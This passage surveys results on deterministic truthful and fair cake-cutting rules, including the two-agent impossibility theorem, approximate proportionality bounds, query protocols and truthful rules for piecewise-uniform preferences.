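Hungry agents matter because the earlier partial results that Bu and colleagues list each needed a further condition on the rule. Aziz and Ye showed in 2014 that no truthful rule is both proportional and Pareto-efficient. *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (Menon and Larson, 2017) ruled out deterministic, truthful and proportional rules that are non-wasteful, meaning that they never give a part to an agent who values it at zero while another agent wants it. This result holds even if the rule is only roughly truthful and roughly proportional. Bei and colleagues ruled out truthful proportional rules that are non-wasteful, and also those that allocate each part of the cake based on the agents' values for it,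 regardless of its position.

Dropping the condition would get around all of these, but not the theorem, whose proof assumes nothing about waste, efficiency or position. A deterministic rule can't be both truthful and proportional even if it wastes some cake or takes position into account. When everyone is hungry, every part of the cake has value to every agent, so every rule is non-wasteful by default. The small densities in the six instances are 0.05 rather than zero so that the difficulty can't be attributed to parts that one of the agents doesn't want.

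### Why the pieces can be scattered

The proof does not depend on dividing the cake into four quarters from left to right. If the rule in Instance 1 gives agent 1 the odd-numbered hundredths of the cake and agent 2 the even-numbered ones, then agent 2's density in Instance 2 is 0.05 on the odd hundredths and 1 on the even ones. This preference may be implausible, but the proof continues as before.

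This works because every density in the proof is constant on each of the four quarters, so a piece's value depends only on what length of each quarter it contains. Cutting the cake into strips and rearranging them so that the four quarters lie side by side would not change any number in the proof.

Chen and colleagues define a piece of cake as a finite union of intervals, so a density that is constant on X₁ and on X₂ has finitely many breakpoints, however many cuts the rule makes. The comb is therefore an admissible report. The instances are built after the rule has chosen X₁ and X₂, so finer cutting only gives agent 2 a longer list of intervals to report.

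Some earlier impossibility results required each agent to receive one unbroken interval. When two agents share the whole cake this way, the rule decides only where to cut and who gets the left side. Bhattacharya and Khare prove their theorem in this setting. Their proof also uses a sequence of instances, built from only three preferences, and ends with an agent who gains by reporting one of the other preferences. They note that, for agents with additive values, their result also follows from the theorem of Bu and colleagues, because an envy-free and efficient allocation is proportional.

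### Why more computing power doesn't help

In the theorem, a rule is any function from reports to allocations, whether a one-line formula, a program that runs for a thousand years, or an infinite table that nobody could write down. The proof uses only the rule's outputs in the six instances, so it holds however the rule produces them.

Finding a fair allocation is also easy once the densities are known. For piecewise-constant densities, the interval-splitting rule does it with very little computation. This is partly why Chen and colleagues chose to study simple densities. At the time, nobody knew how to find an envy-free division for larger groups with arbitrary tastes in a bounded number of steps.

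That difficulty belongs to a different model, the Robertson–Webb model, which researchers use when densities are too complicated to report in full. In this model, a referee may ask an agent only two kinds of question: how much a given interval is worth to them, and where an interval with a given starting point must end to be worth a given amount. The Aziz–Mackenzie procedure of 2016 needed an astronomically large number of these questions. Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, reduces the number to the order of n⁶ log n for n agents, provided that each agent values a piece at the sum of its parts and gives no value to single points. His procedure is envy-free and hands out the entire cake, so it is also proportional. It assumes that the agents answer honestly.

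Asking questions one at a time makes lying harder to prevent, because agents can adapt each answer to what has already happened. Bu and colleagues cite a proof by Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia that no truthful envy-free procedure in this model can use only a bounded number of questions. *Equivalence of Models of Cake-Cutting Protocols* (2021) reports a stronger result by Brânzei and Miltersen. With two agents, a truthful procedure of this kind always gives the entire cake to the same agent, and with more agents at least one of them always gets nothing.

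Full reports give the designer more options than that. The rule that always gives each agent a fixed half of the cake is truthful, and it usually gives an agent with ordinary tastes something of value. The theorem is also harder to prove for full reports, because agents have only one chance to lie, so the proof has to show that truthfulness and proportionality conflict even in a single round.

### Why throwing cake away doesn't help

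A rule without money might discourage lies by leaving some of the cake unallocated when a report looks suspicious. This would work something like a fine, so that the liar gains nothing.

In the first five instances, the rule must allocate the whole cake, apart from isolated points that are worth nothing. In Instance 1, both agents need a length of 0.5. In Instances 2 and 5, agent 1 needs 0.5 and agent 2 must have all of X₂. In Instances 3 and 4, agent 2 reaches 0.2625 only by taking everything that agent 1 doesn't. In Instance 6, the calculation already gives agent 1 everything that agent 2 doesn't need, and agent 1 still falls short. Discarding some of the cake would only leave agent 1 with less.

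The fine also fails for a more general reason. The rule depends only on the reports, so it must treat a lie the same way as an identical honest report. Suppose it throws away cake to deter agent 1 of Instance 2 from making the report of agent 1 in Instance 3. It must then also throw away cake in Instance 3, where agent 1 makes that report honestly and has exactly half the cake by their own measure, so any loss would leave them with less than a proportional share.

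Disposal does help when agents regard some parts as worthless. Chen and colleagues use it in their deterministic rule for agents who either want a part or don't, because it stops an agent from hiding interest in a part and hoping to receive it as a leftover. When both agents are hungry, they value every part, so there are no leftovers and both lose value whenever a strip is discarded.

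## How far does the impossibility reach?

Instead of throwing cake away, a designer could guarantee each agent slightly less than a fair share and hope that this removes the incentive to lie. Few people would object to a truthful rule that guaranteed each of two agents a piece worth 49 percent of the cake by their own measure.

Bu and colleagues extend the impossibility to some approximately proportional rules. A rule is α-approximately proportional, for α between 0 and 1, if each of the n agents always gets at least α/n of the total by their own measure, so α = 1 is ordinary proportionality. They prove that no deterministic truthful rule for two agents achieves α = 0.974031, under the same conditions as in their exact theorem. Half of 0.974031 is about 0.487, so no such rule can guarantee both agents 48.8 percent of the total by their own measures.

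### Between nothing and 48.7 percent

The proof resembles the one with six instances, except that each instance now fixes the allocation only roughly. Suppose, for example, that the rule still gives each agent exactly half the cake when both densities are uniform. In Instance 3, where both agents prefer X₂, exact proportionality left agent 1 with a length of 0.25 from X₂. With α = 0.974031, agent 1 needs a value of only about 0.365 instead of 0.375, and agent 2 needs 0.256 instead of 0.2625. Agent 1's length from X₂ can then be anything from about 0.23 to 0.26. The later instances build on these pieces, so the uncertainty grows. The contradiction disappears once the uncertainty is as large as the gap in Instance 6 between what agent 1 can get honestly and by lying.

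Therefore, 0.974031 is probably the limit of this method of proof, and the limit for truthful rules may be much lower. The best known guarantee for piecewise-constant densities is α = 0. Each truthful rule that Bu and colleagues list either ignores the reports of one or more agents or can leave an agent with a worthless piece.

They pose two open questions about this gap. The first is whether a truthful rule can achieve any ratio α above zero, which is unknown even for two agents. The second, weaker question is whether a truthful rule can always give every agent a piece with some positive value to them. If the agents are hungry, it can, by giving everyone an equal length and ignoring the reports. But such a piece can be worth arbitrarily little to its owner, so the equal-length rule guarantees no ratio above zero.

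### Three or more agents

The theorem is about two agents. It rules out a method that works for groups of every size, but a truthful proportional rule might still exist for exactly three agents.

Suppose that such a rule exists. Fix an arbitrary density as agent 3's report before agents 1 and 2 report, and discard whatever agent 3 receives. This leaves a truthful rule for two agents, because neither could gain by lying in the original rule, whatever agent 3 reported. It guarantees each of them a third of the cake, which is two thirds of the half that proportionality requires for two agents, so α = 2/3. The bound of 0.974 doesn't exclude this value, so there is no contradiction.

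With n agents, the same step fixes n − 2 reports and leaves a two-agent rule that guarantees each agent 1/n, a ratio of 2/n. The ratio is 0.5 for four agents and 0.2 for ten, so the existing bound gets further from ruling out such a rule as the group grows. A stronger bound for two agents could extend the impossibility to larger groups. If no truthful rule could guarantee two agents a third each, none could be proportional for three. If no truthful rule for two agents had a positive ratio, none could be proportional for a group of any size.

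Mathematicians often extend a two-agent impossibility by adding dummy agents, who value only a separate stretch of cake that the two original agents don't want. Bu and colleagues explain that this fails here because, with n agents, proportionality guarantees agents 1 and 2 only 1/n each instead of half. The rule can give them that much and give the rest of what they want to the dummies, who don't value it. The resulting allocation can even be envy-free, since agent 1 gets 1/n of the cake's value and need not value any other share more highly.

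They conjecture that, for every fixed number of agents from two up, no truthful rule is proportional. This conjecture and the questions about smaller ratios still seem to be open. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026), which Tao co-wrote, still gives the two-agent theorem as the limit for deterministic rules in its survey of the field.

### A proof for rules that do not waste cake

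Dummy agents do work if the rule is non-wasteful, because such a rule can't give them cake that only the others want. In *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, Menon and Larson prove that no deterministic, truthful and non-wasteful rule can guarantee every agent any positive share, however many agents there are.

The proof for two agents uses three instances. Suppose a truthful, non-wasteful rule always gives each agent at least a share s of the cake's total value, where s may be tiny.

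1. Both agents value the whole cake uniformly. The rule gives them pieces A₁ and A₂, which together make up the cake, and neither piece is empty because s is positive.
2. Agent 1 now wants only A₁, and agent 2 is unchanged. Agent 1 must get all of A₁, since a uniform report would get it. Only agent 2 wants A₂, so agent 2 gets exactly A₂.
3. Agent 1 still wants only A₁. Agent 2 now puts just s/2 of the cake's value on A₂ and the rest on A₁. Agent 2 again gets all of A₂, but it is worth less than s to them, so the rule must add some of A₁.

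In the second instance, agent 2 cares only about length and gets A₂. If they report the density from the third instance, they get A₂ and some of A₁, so the rule is not truthful.

The proof extends to n agents if agents 1 and 2 value only the first 2/n of the cake and the other agents value only the rest. The rule can't give the other agents any of the first part, so agents 1 and 2 divide it between them and the three steps work as before. Bei and colleagues use almost the same instances to show that no truthful non-wasteful rule for two agents is envy-free.

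The impossibility also holds for rules that are only roughly truthful. Menon and Larson show that no deterministic non-wasteful rule for n agents can both limit an agent's gain from lying to ε₁ of the cake's value and guarantee each agent at least 1/n − ε₂ if 3ε₁ + ε₂ < 1/n. With two agents, a deterministic non-wasteful rule that guarantees each of them half the cake's value must therefore allow lies that gain about a sixth of that value or more.

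The three instances require agents who place no value on some parts of the cake, so they don't settle whether a truthful rule can guarantee a positive share to each agent when all are hungry, meaning that they value every part.

### Unbroken shares, efficiency and position

Researchers proved similar results for other requirements between 2013 and 2017, while the general question was still open. The table lists these results for deterministic truthful rules. The results on unbroken and position-oblivious rules assume that every part of the cake that somebody wants goes to someone.

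| Extra requirement on the rule | What the rule then cannot guarantee | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets one unbroken interval | any positive share for everyone | every n ≥ 2 |
| Pareto-efficient | any positive share for everyone | every n ≥ 2 |
| Position-oblivious | envy-freeness | two |

The first row is a theorem of Menon and Larson. They also show that, for two hungry agents who each get one interval, the largest possible gain from lying and the shortfall from half must add up to at least 0.5. A proportional rule has no shortfall, so it must let somebody gain almost half the cake by lying. Under cut-and-choose, the cutter in the running example went from 0.5 to 0.949, and no proportional rule with unbroken shares has a smaller maximum gain.

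Three possible tastes are enough to cause the conflict. Bhattacharya and Khare use as their example densities equal to 1/(2c) on [0, c] and 1/(2(1 − c)) on the rest, which put half the cake's value on each side of c. If the agents' tastes may include those with c = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, no truthful and envy-free rule can allocate the whole cake as two intervals. Bhattacharya and Khare leave open whether their theorem extends to more than two agents.

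The second row follows from the non-wasteful case. If an agent holds a part they don't want while somebody else wants it, moving that part helps one agent and hurts nobody, so an efficient rule is never wasteful. A stronger result holds for two agents. Schummer showed in 1996 that a truthful and efficient rule for dividing several homogeneous goods between them gives everything to one fixed agent, a dictator. Aziz and Ye apply this to cakes in *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (2013). Everyone knows the boundaries of Schummer's goods, so hidden breakpoints don't cause the difficulty. The two farmers who share fuel and harvester time can have a truthful and envy-free rule, but it can't also be efficient.

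A rule is position-oblivious if a part's position on the cake doesn't affect how the rule divides it. If two instances contain the same length of cake for every combination of the agents' densities, the rule must give each agent the same length of each combination in both. The rule that splits every interval between breakpoints into equal lengths is position-oblivious. Cut-and-choose isn't, because moving the cherries from the end of the cake to the middle can change how many of them the chooser gets.

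Bei and colleagues start with two agents who both want the same stretch and get half of it each. If agent 2 instead wants only the half it received, a truthful rule must give it that whole half. A position-oblivious rule must treat every half the same way, so an agent who wants exactly half of what the other wants always gets all of that half.

Suppose agent 1 wants only the first third of the cake, and agent 2 wants the first third and another third elsewhere. Agent 1 gets the whole first third, so agent 2 gets at most a length of 1/3 of the cake they want. But agent 2 could report a high density on the first third and a tiny one on the rest. A fair rule must then give them nearly half of the first third and at least a third of the cake from the rest. If the piece from the rest contains the other third they want, lying gets them a length of almost 1/2 of the cake they want.

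For exact fairness, the theorem of Bu and colleagues has since made the condition on position unnecessary. The first two rows of the table are still stronger than that theorem in two ways, because they exclude every positive ratio and cover groups of every size. So if a truthful rule guarantees two agents 40 percent each, it must sometimes be inefficient, sometimes waste cake that somebody wants, and sometimes either break up somebody's share or throw wanted cake away.

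### Rules that ask questions

All these rules collect every agent's complete density at once. In the Robertson–Webb model, a rule instead uses two types of query. Evalᵢ(x, y) returns the value of [x, y] to agent i, and Cutᵢ(x, r) returns the point y at which [x, y] is worth exactly r to agent i.

In the running example, Eval₂(0, 0.05) and Cut₁(0, 0.5) are both 0.5. Cut-and-choose needs two questions. Cut₁(0, 0.5) gives the point y where the cake is cut, and Eval₂(0, y) shows which side agent 2 prefers. Researchers call a rule of this kind a protocol.

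The model has two versions. In one, the protocol may cut anywhere once it has finished its questions. In the stricter version, it may cut only at points that agents have marked in their answers. Menon and Larson note that Brânzei and Miltersen used the stricter version in 2015 for their dictatorship theorem, under which every deterministic truthful protocol for hungry agents leaves at least one of them with nothing. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) describes this theorem as the main result relating fairness to incentives in this field.

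The reason is easiest to see in a protocol that makes only one cut. Suppose the protocol asks agent 1 for the point that halves the cake's value to agent 1, and may then ask agent 2 what the two sides are worth. It can cut only at agent 1's mark, so agent 1 gets the left side, the right side, everything or nothing, and agent 2 gets the rest. Suppose also that agent 2's density is fixed and agent 2 answers honestly.

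Agent 1's honest mark could be any point between 0 and 1. If two different marks both gave agent 1 the left side, agent 1 could get more cake by reporting the larger mark when the smaller was honest. Likewise, if two marks both gave agent 1 the right side, agent 1 could get more by reporting the smaller mark when the larger was honest. So in a truthful protocol, at most two marks can lead to a split, and every other mark gives the whole cake to one agent.

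If any mark gave agent 1 the whole cake, agent 1 would always report it, so truthfulness requires every mark to give agent 1 the whole cake. If no mark does, almost all marks leave agent 1 with nothing. Agent 1 would then lie to reach any mark that led to a split, so no such mark can exist and agent 2 always gets everything. Agent 2's answers can't change who gets the cake either, because agent 2 would always give any answers that won it.

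Protocols with more questions face the same problem. When two agents share a cake, each cut between their shares is a boundary of both, so whichever agent marked it would like to move it. A longer protocol can respond to a moved mark by asking different questions afterwards, so the general proof must handle cases that this one does not.

With three agents, the agent who marks the cut need not receive a piece next to it. Agent 3 can mark the point that splits the cake into two pieces they value equally, agent 1 can take the side they prefer, and agent 2 can have the other. This protocol is truthful because agent 3 gets nothing whatever they answer, agent 1 gets their preferred side by answering honestly, and agent 2 answers no questions. However, agent 3 may see no reason to take part.

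A rule that collects full reports can cut the good at a point no agent has marked, so it can use a fixed equal split, which gives every hungry agent something. When agents may not be hungry, it remains open whether a truthful rule can always give everyone something of value. Bu and colleagues point out that if none can, rules that collect full reports have the same limitation as rules that ask questions.

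In 2013, Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia proved a more limited result, that no truthful and envy-free protocol for piecewise-constant densities can bound its number of questions by a function of only the number of agents and the total number of breakpoints. Menon and Larson report that the main result of the same work was a protocol for piecewise-linear densities. If the agents are honest, Aziz's 2026 protocol reaches an envy-free division after a number of questions that depends only on the number of agents, so the remaining obstacle is that some agents may lie.

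### Why answers in sequence leave more room to lie

When agents answer one after another, a lie can change what the others say later. Bei and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose that two agents each report a complete density, as before, but agent 2 sees agent 1's report before answering. Suppose also that the rule is envy-free and gives out every part that somebody wants.

If both agents report uniform densities, the rule gives each of them half the length of the cake, A₁ to agent 1 and A₂ to agent 2. Let agent 1's true density be 1 on A₁ and 0 on A₂. Suppose agent 2 reports a uniform density if agent 1 does, and otherwise reports a density of 1 on A₁ and 0.5 on A₂.

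If agent 1 is honest, agent 2's reported total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the rule must give agent 2 a reported value of at least 0.375. All of A₂ is worth only 0.25, so agent 2 also gets a length of at least 0.125 from A₁. Agent 1 is left with at most 0.375. If agent 1 instead reports a uniform density, agent 2 does the same, and agent 1 gets all of A₁, worth 0.5. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy for agent 1, so no such rule is truthful.

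This proof uses two pairs of reports, while the proof for simultaneous reports needs six. The agents have ordinary tastes, and the proof works because agent 2's report depends on what agent 1 has just reported. If the reports were sealed, a lie by agent 1 would not change agent 2's report.

Agent 2's plan is not honest for any density, because a person's true tastes don't depend on someone else's report. The plan may not even be good for agent 2. But a dominant strategy has to be best against everything the others might do, including strange behaviour like this. With sealed reports, allowing for strange behaviour adds nothing, because any single report could be honest. When agents report in sequence, agent 2 can also make threats and promises, and a truthful rule has to withstand those.

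An agent can react only to answers they know about, so the extra room depends on which answers the agents can see. Menon and Larson show that a protocol that asks questions can closely imitate any rule based on sealed reports, if the protocol may cut anywhere and no density has more than k breakpoints. The protocol asks each agent to mark the cake into pieces worth ε/(2k) each, and assumes that the agent's density is constant between marks. This assumption is wrong only for pieces that contain a breakpoint, of which there are at most k, so the protocol misjudges the value of any share by at most ε/2.

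The protocol then applies the sealed-report rule to these approximate densities. If that rule were truthful and proportional, an agent could gain at most ε by answering as if they had a different density, and would fall short of a proportional share by less than ε. With two agents, five breakpoints and ε = 0.01, each agent makes 1,000 marks. No question depends on another agent's answers, so the agents could answer separately.

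In 2017, when the general question was still open, Menon and Larson suggested that this link might help to answer it. If, for some ε, no protocol of this kind could be both roughly truthful and roughly proportional, then no sealed-report rule could be exactly both. Bu and colleagues found their six instances without using such protocols.

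## For which preferences do deterministic truthful and fair rules exist?

The impossibility theorem does not apply when agents' preferences are known to be restricted in certain ways. Deterministic rules that are truthful and envy-free exist for piecewise-uniform densities, where each agent's density is the same on every part they want and zero elsewhere. They also exist for monotone densities, if all the agents' densities increase from left to right or all decrease.

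### Splitting what both agents want

An agent with a piecewise-uniform density, like the researchers who can use a shared server only at certain times, can report it as a list of the intervals they want. A share is then worth the length of wanted cake in it. The rule that Chen and colleagues found for two such agents has three steps:

1. Discard every part that neither agent wants.
2. Give each part that only one agent wants to that agent.
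3. Split the contested parts, which both agents want, so that the two agents end up with equal total lengths. If one agent's uncontested parts are already longer than everything the other agent wants, give all the contested parts to the other agent.

Suppose agent 1 wants [0, 0.7] and agent 2 wants [0.4, 0.9]. The rule discards [0.9, 1], which neither wants, and gives each agent half of the remaining length, or 0.45. Agent 1 gets [0, 0.4] and agent 2 gets [0.7, 0.9]. Both want [0.4, 0.7], so the rule brings each total to 0.45 by giving agent 1 a length of 0.05 from that interval and agent 2 a length of 0.25. The table shows what happens if agent 1 lies.

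| Agent 1 reports | Only agent 1 claims | Contested | Each agent gets | Wanted cake in agent 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.7] (honest) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| [0, 0.7] and [0.9, 1] | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| [0.1, 0.7] | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| [0, 0.9] | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | at most 0.45 |

In the second row, agent 1 claims to want a stretch of length 0.1 that is worthless to them. They get it, but lose all of their contested cake. In the third row, agent 1 hides a stretch that only they want, hoping to seem in greater need of the contested cake. They get 0.05 more of the contested cake, but lose the 0.1 they hid.

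These numbers follow from a fixed rate of exchange. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the lengths that only agent 1 and only agent 2 claim, and let c be the contested length. Agent 1's part of the contested cake is

(c − ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2,

or the nearest possible amount if this is below 0 or above c. If agent 1 adds a length k to ℓ₁ by exaggerating, they receive k of cake they don't want and may lose up to k/2 of cake they do. If they reduce ℓ₁ by k, they lose k and gain at most k/2. Lies about the parts that agent 2 wants achieve nothing either, because c + ℓ₂ is the total length agent 2 claims, which agent 1 cannot change. In the last row of the table, agent 1 claims agent 2's stretch and still gets 0.45, some of which may now be worthless to them.

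The rule is also envy-free. If both agents get the same length of cake they want, neither wants more of the other's share than of their own. If agent 2 gets everything they want, agent 1's uncontested parts are longer than everything agent 2 wants, and so longer than the contested parts. Agent 1 therefore gets more than half of what they want.

In the running example, this rule gives agent 2 the first tenth, which is the only part they want, and agent 1 everything else. Agent 1 therefore gets 0.9 by being honest, compared with 0.5 for an honest cutter under cut-and-choose.

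### Serving the group that wants least

With more than two agents, the rule takes each group of agents and divides the length of remaining cake that at least one member wants by the number of members. It picks the group with the smallest average, gives each member exactly that length of cake, all from parts the member wants, and removes those agents and everything they wanted. It then repeats the process with the remaining agents and cake.

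In an example from Chen and colleagues, three agents want [0, 0.1], [0, 0.39] and [0, 0.6]. The average is 0.1 for agent 1 alone, 0.39 / 2 = 0.195 for agents 1 and 2 together, and 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 for all three. Agent 1 alone has the smallest average of any group, so agent 1 gets [0, 0.1]. Of what remains, agents 2 and 3 together want a length of 0.5, an average of 0.25, while agent 2 alone has an average of 0.29. The rule therefore serves them together, for instance with [0.1, 0.35] and [0.35, 0.6].

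Agent 1 gains nothing by claiming [0, 0.2]. Their average rises to 0.2, so the rule serves agents 1 and 2 together and each gets 0.195, but agent 1 wants only 0.1 of the cake and was already getting all of it. If agent 1 really wants [0, 0.2] and claims [0, 0.1] to be served first, they get 0.1 instead of 0.195. Agent 2 does no better by claiming [0, 0.7], which raises the average for agents 2 and 3 to 0.3. Agent 3 then takes 0.3 of the cake between 0.1 and 0.6, leaving agent 2 with 0.2 of it plus 0.1 that is worthless to them.

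The general proof works the same way. Suppose an honest agent belongs to the first group served, whose m members together want a length D, so each gets D/m. A lie by this agent can have two effects on the smallest average.

- It falls below D/m. Only groups that include the liar can have a new average, so the liar is in the group served first and gets less than D/m.
- It stays at D/m or above. The averages never fall from one round to the next, so every agent gets at least D/m. The other m − 1 members take theirs out of the cake that the group wants, which leaves the liar at most D − (m − 1)·D/m = D/m.

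An agent served later can join an earlier group only by bringing that group's average down to that of the group already chosen, and that average is no more than the agent would have received by waiting.

The order of service also makes the rule envy-free. Members of an agent's own group get the same length as the agent, members of earlier groups get no more, and members of later groups get only cake that the agent doesn't want.

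The rule can always give every member of the chosen group exactly the group's average amount of cake, all from parts they want. If it couldn't, some of the members would together want too little cake, so they would form a group with a smaller average, and the rule would have chosen that group instead. Chen and colleagues prove this by treating the cake as liquid that flows from intervals to the agents who want them. The same method quickly finds the group with the smallest average, which matters because 20 agents can form more than a million groups.

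The rule is truthful, envy-free, proportional and Pareto-efficient for any number of agents. It also favours those who get least, in that for every k, the k shortest shares add up to at least as much as in any other allocation that gives agents only cake they want. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) credits Aziz and Ye with later showing that the rule maximises the product of the agents' values and is proof against coordinated lies by a group of agents.

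An agent may still want to keep their preferences secret. For example, a firm that asks for particular advertising slots may reveal when it plans to launch a product. In *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy*, Salman, Tassa and colleagues (2026) built a version of the rule in which the agents split their reports into encrypted shares and several servers compute the allocation from those shares. If more than half of the servers are honest, nobody learns anything except the allocation, and the designer can arrange for each agent to see only their own piece.

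### One number describes the rules for two agents

Are there other truthful rules for piecewise-uniform densities? Maya and Nisan (2012), in *Incentive Compatible Two Player Cake Cutting*, begin with a simple case in which agent 1 wants [0, a], agent 2 wants [1 − b, 1], and the rule must give each agent an interval that starts at their own end of the cake. They consider only rules that give every wanted part to someone who wants it and nobody a part they don't want. Such a rule is truthful exactly when there is a number θ between 0 and 1 for which agent 1 always gets the length

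min{a, max{1 − b, θ}}

and agent 2 gets everything else that they want.

The number θ marks a point on the cake. Each agent can take what they want from their own end up to θ, and can go past it only where the other agent doesn't want the cake. For example, if a = 0.8, b = 0.7 and θ = 0.6, agent 1 gets [0, 0.6] and agent 2 gets [0.6, 1]. If agent 2 instead wants only the last 0.1 of the cake, agent 1 gets all 0.8 that they want.

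No other truthful rules exist here. When agent 2's claim b is fixed, agent 1's share cannot shrink as their claim a grows, or an agent who wanted more would claim less. If agent 1 gets less than they claim, a longer claim cannot increase their share, or they would falsely make that claim to get more of the stretch they want. So agent 1 gets everything they claim up to some cap, and exactly the cap if they claim more. This cap can depend only on b. The same holds for agent 2, whose cap can depend only on a.

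Let θ be agent 1's share when both agents want the whole cake. Agent 2's cap is then 1 − θ whenever agent 1 wants the whole cake. In that case, let b be the amount agent 2 wants. If b < 1 − θ, agent 2 gets b and agent 1 gets the remaining 1 − b. Otherwise agent 2 gets 1 − θ and agent 1 gets θ. Agent 1's cap is therefore max{1 − b, θ}.

Only θ = 0.5 makes the rule envy-free, since two agents who both want the whole cake get θ and 1 − θ of it. With θ = 0, agent 2 takes whatever they want and agent 1 gets what is left.

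When the agents want arbitrary sets of intervals, each θ still gives a truthful rule, in which agent 1's target is a fraction θ of all the cake that at least one agent wants. Setting θ = 0.5 gives the rule of Chen and colleagues. Other truthful rules exist, but Maya and Nisan prove that they cannot outperform the θ family on any measure that depends only on the lengths that agents want and receive.

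One such measure is the sum of the agents' values, with each agent's value for all the cake they want set to 1. If agent 1 wants the whole cake and agent 2 wants the first 0.732 of it, the rule with θ = 0.5 gives them 0.5 each. Agent 1 values their share at 0.5 and agent 2 at about 0.683, for a total of about 1.183. Giving agent 2 everything they want and agent 1 the rest would raise the total to about 1.268. The rule achieves about 93 percent of that, which is its worst case. Maya and Nisan show that no truthful rule, even a randomised one, has a better worst case.

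### Handing out the whole cake

These rules throw away the parts that nobody claims. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong (2018) point out in *Truthful Fair Division Without Free Disposal* that this isn't always possible. For example, when two hostile countries divide land, any strip that goes to neither may start another dispute.

If the rule of Chen and colleagues is extended to share out the unclaimed parts, agents can sometimes gain by lying. In an example Chen and colleagues give, each agent gets half of every unclaimed stretch, with the left half going to agent 1. Suppose agent 1 wants [0, 0.6] and agent 2 wants [0, 0.2]. If agent 1 is honest, agent 2 gets all of [0, 0.2] and agent 1 gets [0.2, 0.6], a length of 0.4. If agent 1 claims only [0, 0.2], they get half of that stretch plus the left half of the unclaimed [0.2, 1], which is [0.2, 0.6]. That gives them a total length of 0.5 that they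 want. If the rule gives [0.2, 0.6] to agent 2 instead, agent 2 can gain from the same lie when the agents' preferences are swapped.

Bei and colleagues found a rule for two agents that avoids this problem. Agent 1 starts at the left end of the cake and agent 2 at the right end. They eat towards each other at the same speed, jumping instantly over parts they don't claim. If one runs out of claimed cake, the other carries on. When they meet at a point x, agent 1 also gets everything to the right of x that agent 2 jumped over, and agent 2 also gets everything to the left of x that agent 1 jumped over. In effect, x is a point where the cake agent 1 claims to the left of x is as long as the cake agent 2 claims to the right.

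In the earlier example, where agent 1 wants [0, 0.7] and agent 2 wants [0.4, 0.9], the agents meet at 0.45 and each gets 0.45 of the cake they want. If agent 1 hides [0, 0.1], agent 1 starts eating at 0.1 and the agents meet at 0.5, so agent 1 gets only 0.4. The hidden stretch goes to agent 2, who doesn't want it, so that agent 1 can't get it without claiming it. Hiding cake to the right of the meeting point changes nothing, because agent 1 never gets that far. If agent 1 claims unwanted cake, this only wastes time, because agent 2 may be eating cake that agent 1 wants in the meantime.

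The rule is envy-free because each agent eats cake they want at least as fast as the other agent takes it, until nothing they want is left. It is also Pareto-efficient, since each wanted part goes to someone who wants it.

The rule can also divide chores, for which free disposal makes no sense because a rule could throw all the work away. We run the rule as if the agents wanted the chores they dislike, then swap the two shares. Each agent wants the other to end up with as much as possible of the chores they themselves dislike, so honesty is still best.

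### Why the whole-cake rule must play favourites

Suppose agent 1 wants [0, 1] and agent 2 wants [0, 0.5]. Agent 2 jumps from 1 to 0.5 and starts eating there, and the two meet at 0.25. Agent 1 gets [0, 0.25] and [0.5, 1], a total length of 0.75, while agent 2 gets 0.25, half of what they want. If the agents swap preferences, agent 1 eats from 0 to 0.5 while agent 2 eats from 1 to 0.5. Each gets 0.5, which is everything agent 1 wants and half of what agent 2 wants.

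An agent's value therefore depends on whether they are agent 1 or agent 2, as well as on the two reports. A rule is anonymous if swapping the reports always swaps the values that the agents receive. The rule of Chen and colleagues is anonymous, and in this example it always gives [0, 0.5] to the agent who wants only that half. Bei and colleagues prove that no truthful rule for two agents can be anonymous if it must hand out the whole cake. They assume no other form of fairness, and their proof uses only agents who want an interval starting at 0, such as time on a machine before a deadline.

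The proof assumes that such a rule exists.

1. Both agents want [0, x]. By anonymity, each gets half of it. Someone also gets the cake just to the right of x, say agent 1, up to some point beyond x.
2. Pick a point y in that extra stretch. If agent 1 wants [0, y] and agent 2 wants [0, x], agent 1 could report [0, x] and get x/2 plus all of [x, y]. They must get at least that much by being honest, which leaves agent 2 at most x/2. By anonymity, the same is true with the agents swapped.
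3. Now both agents want [0, y], and each gets half of it. If agent 1 got more than half of [x, y], agent 2 would get more than half of [0, x]. But then agent 2 in step 2, who wants only [0, x] and gets at most x/2, would gain by claiming [0, y]. The same argument applies to agent 2, so the rule must split [x, y] exactly in half.

Every x has such a stretch to its right, and every stretch contains a rational number. There are uncountably many values of x but only countably many rational numbers, so some rational y lies in the stretches of infinitely many x. When both agents want [0, y], the rule must therefore split [x, y] exactly in half for infinitely many x. This is impossible with finitely many cuts, because as x moves through an interval that belongs to one agent, only that agent's part of [x, y] changes, so the two agents' parts can be equal at no more than one point in each interval.

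The theorem also answers a question that Chen and colleagues had left open, by showing that no way of sharing out the unclaimed parts keeps their rule truthful. The agents get the same values as before however those parts are shared, so the extended rule is still anonymous and the theorem applies to it.

No truthful rule that allocates the whole cake and guarantees both agents something they want can also give each of them a single interval. Nor can such a rule be position-oblivious. Under the rule of Bei and colleagues, for example, when agent 2 wants the whole cake, agent 1 gets 0.5 if they want the left half but only 0.25 if they want the right half.

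Handing out the whole cake also lowers total value. Suppose both agents want only a tiny stretch at the left end. An envy-free rule gives each of them half of it, and one agent, say agent 1, gets at least half of the rest. If agent 1 also wants their piece of the rest, a truthful rule must still give them that piece and half of the tiny stretch. Agent 2 then gets half of what they want, and the sum of values is 1.5, although giving agent 2 the whole tiny stretch would bring it close to 2. In the worst case, any truthful and envy-free rule that hands out the whole cake therefore achieves at most 75 percent of the best possible sum. The eating rule achieves 75 percent, and the rule that discards unclaimed cake achieves 93 percent.

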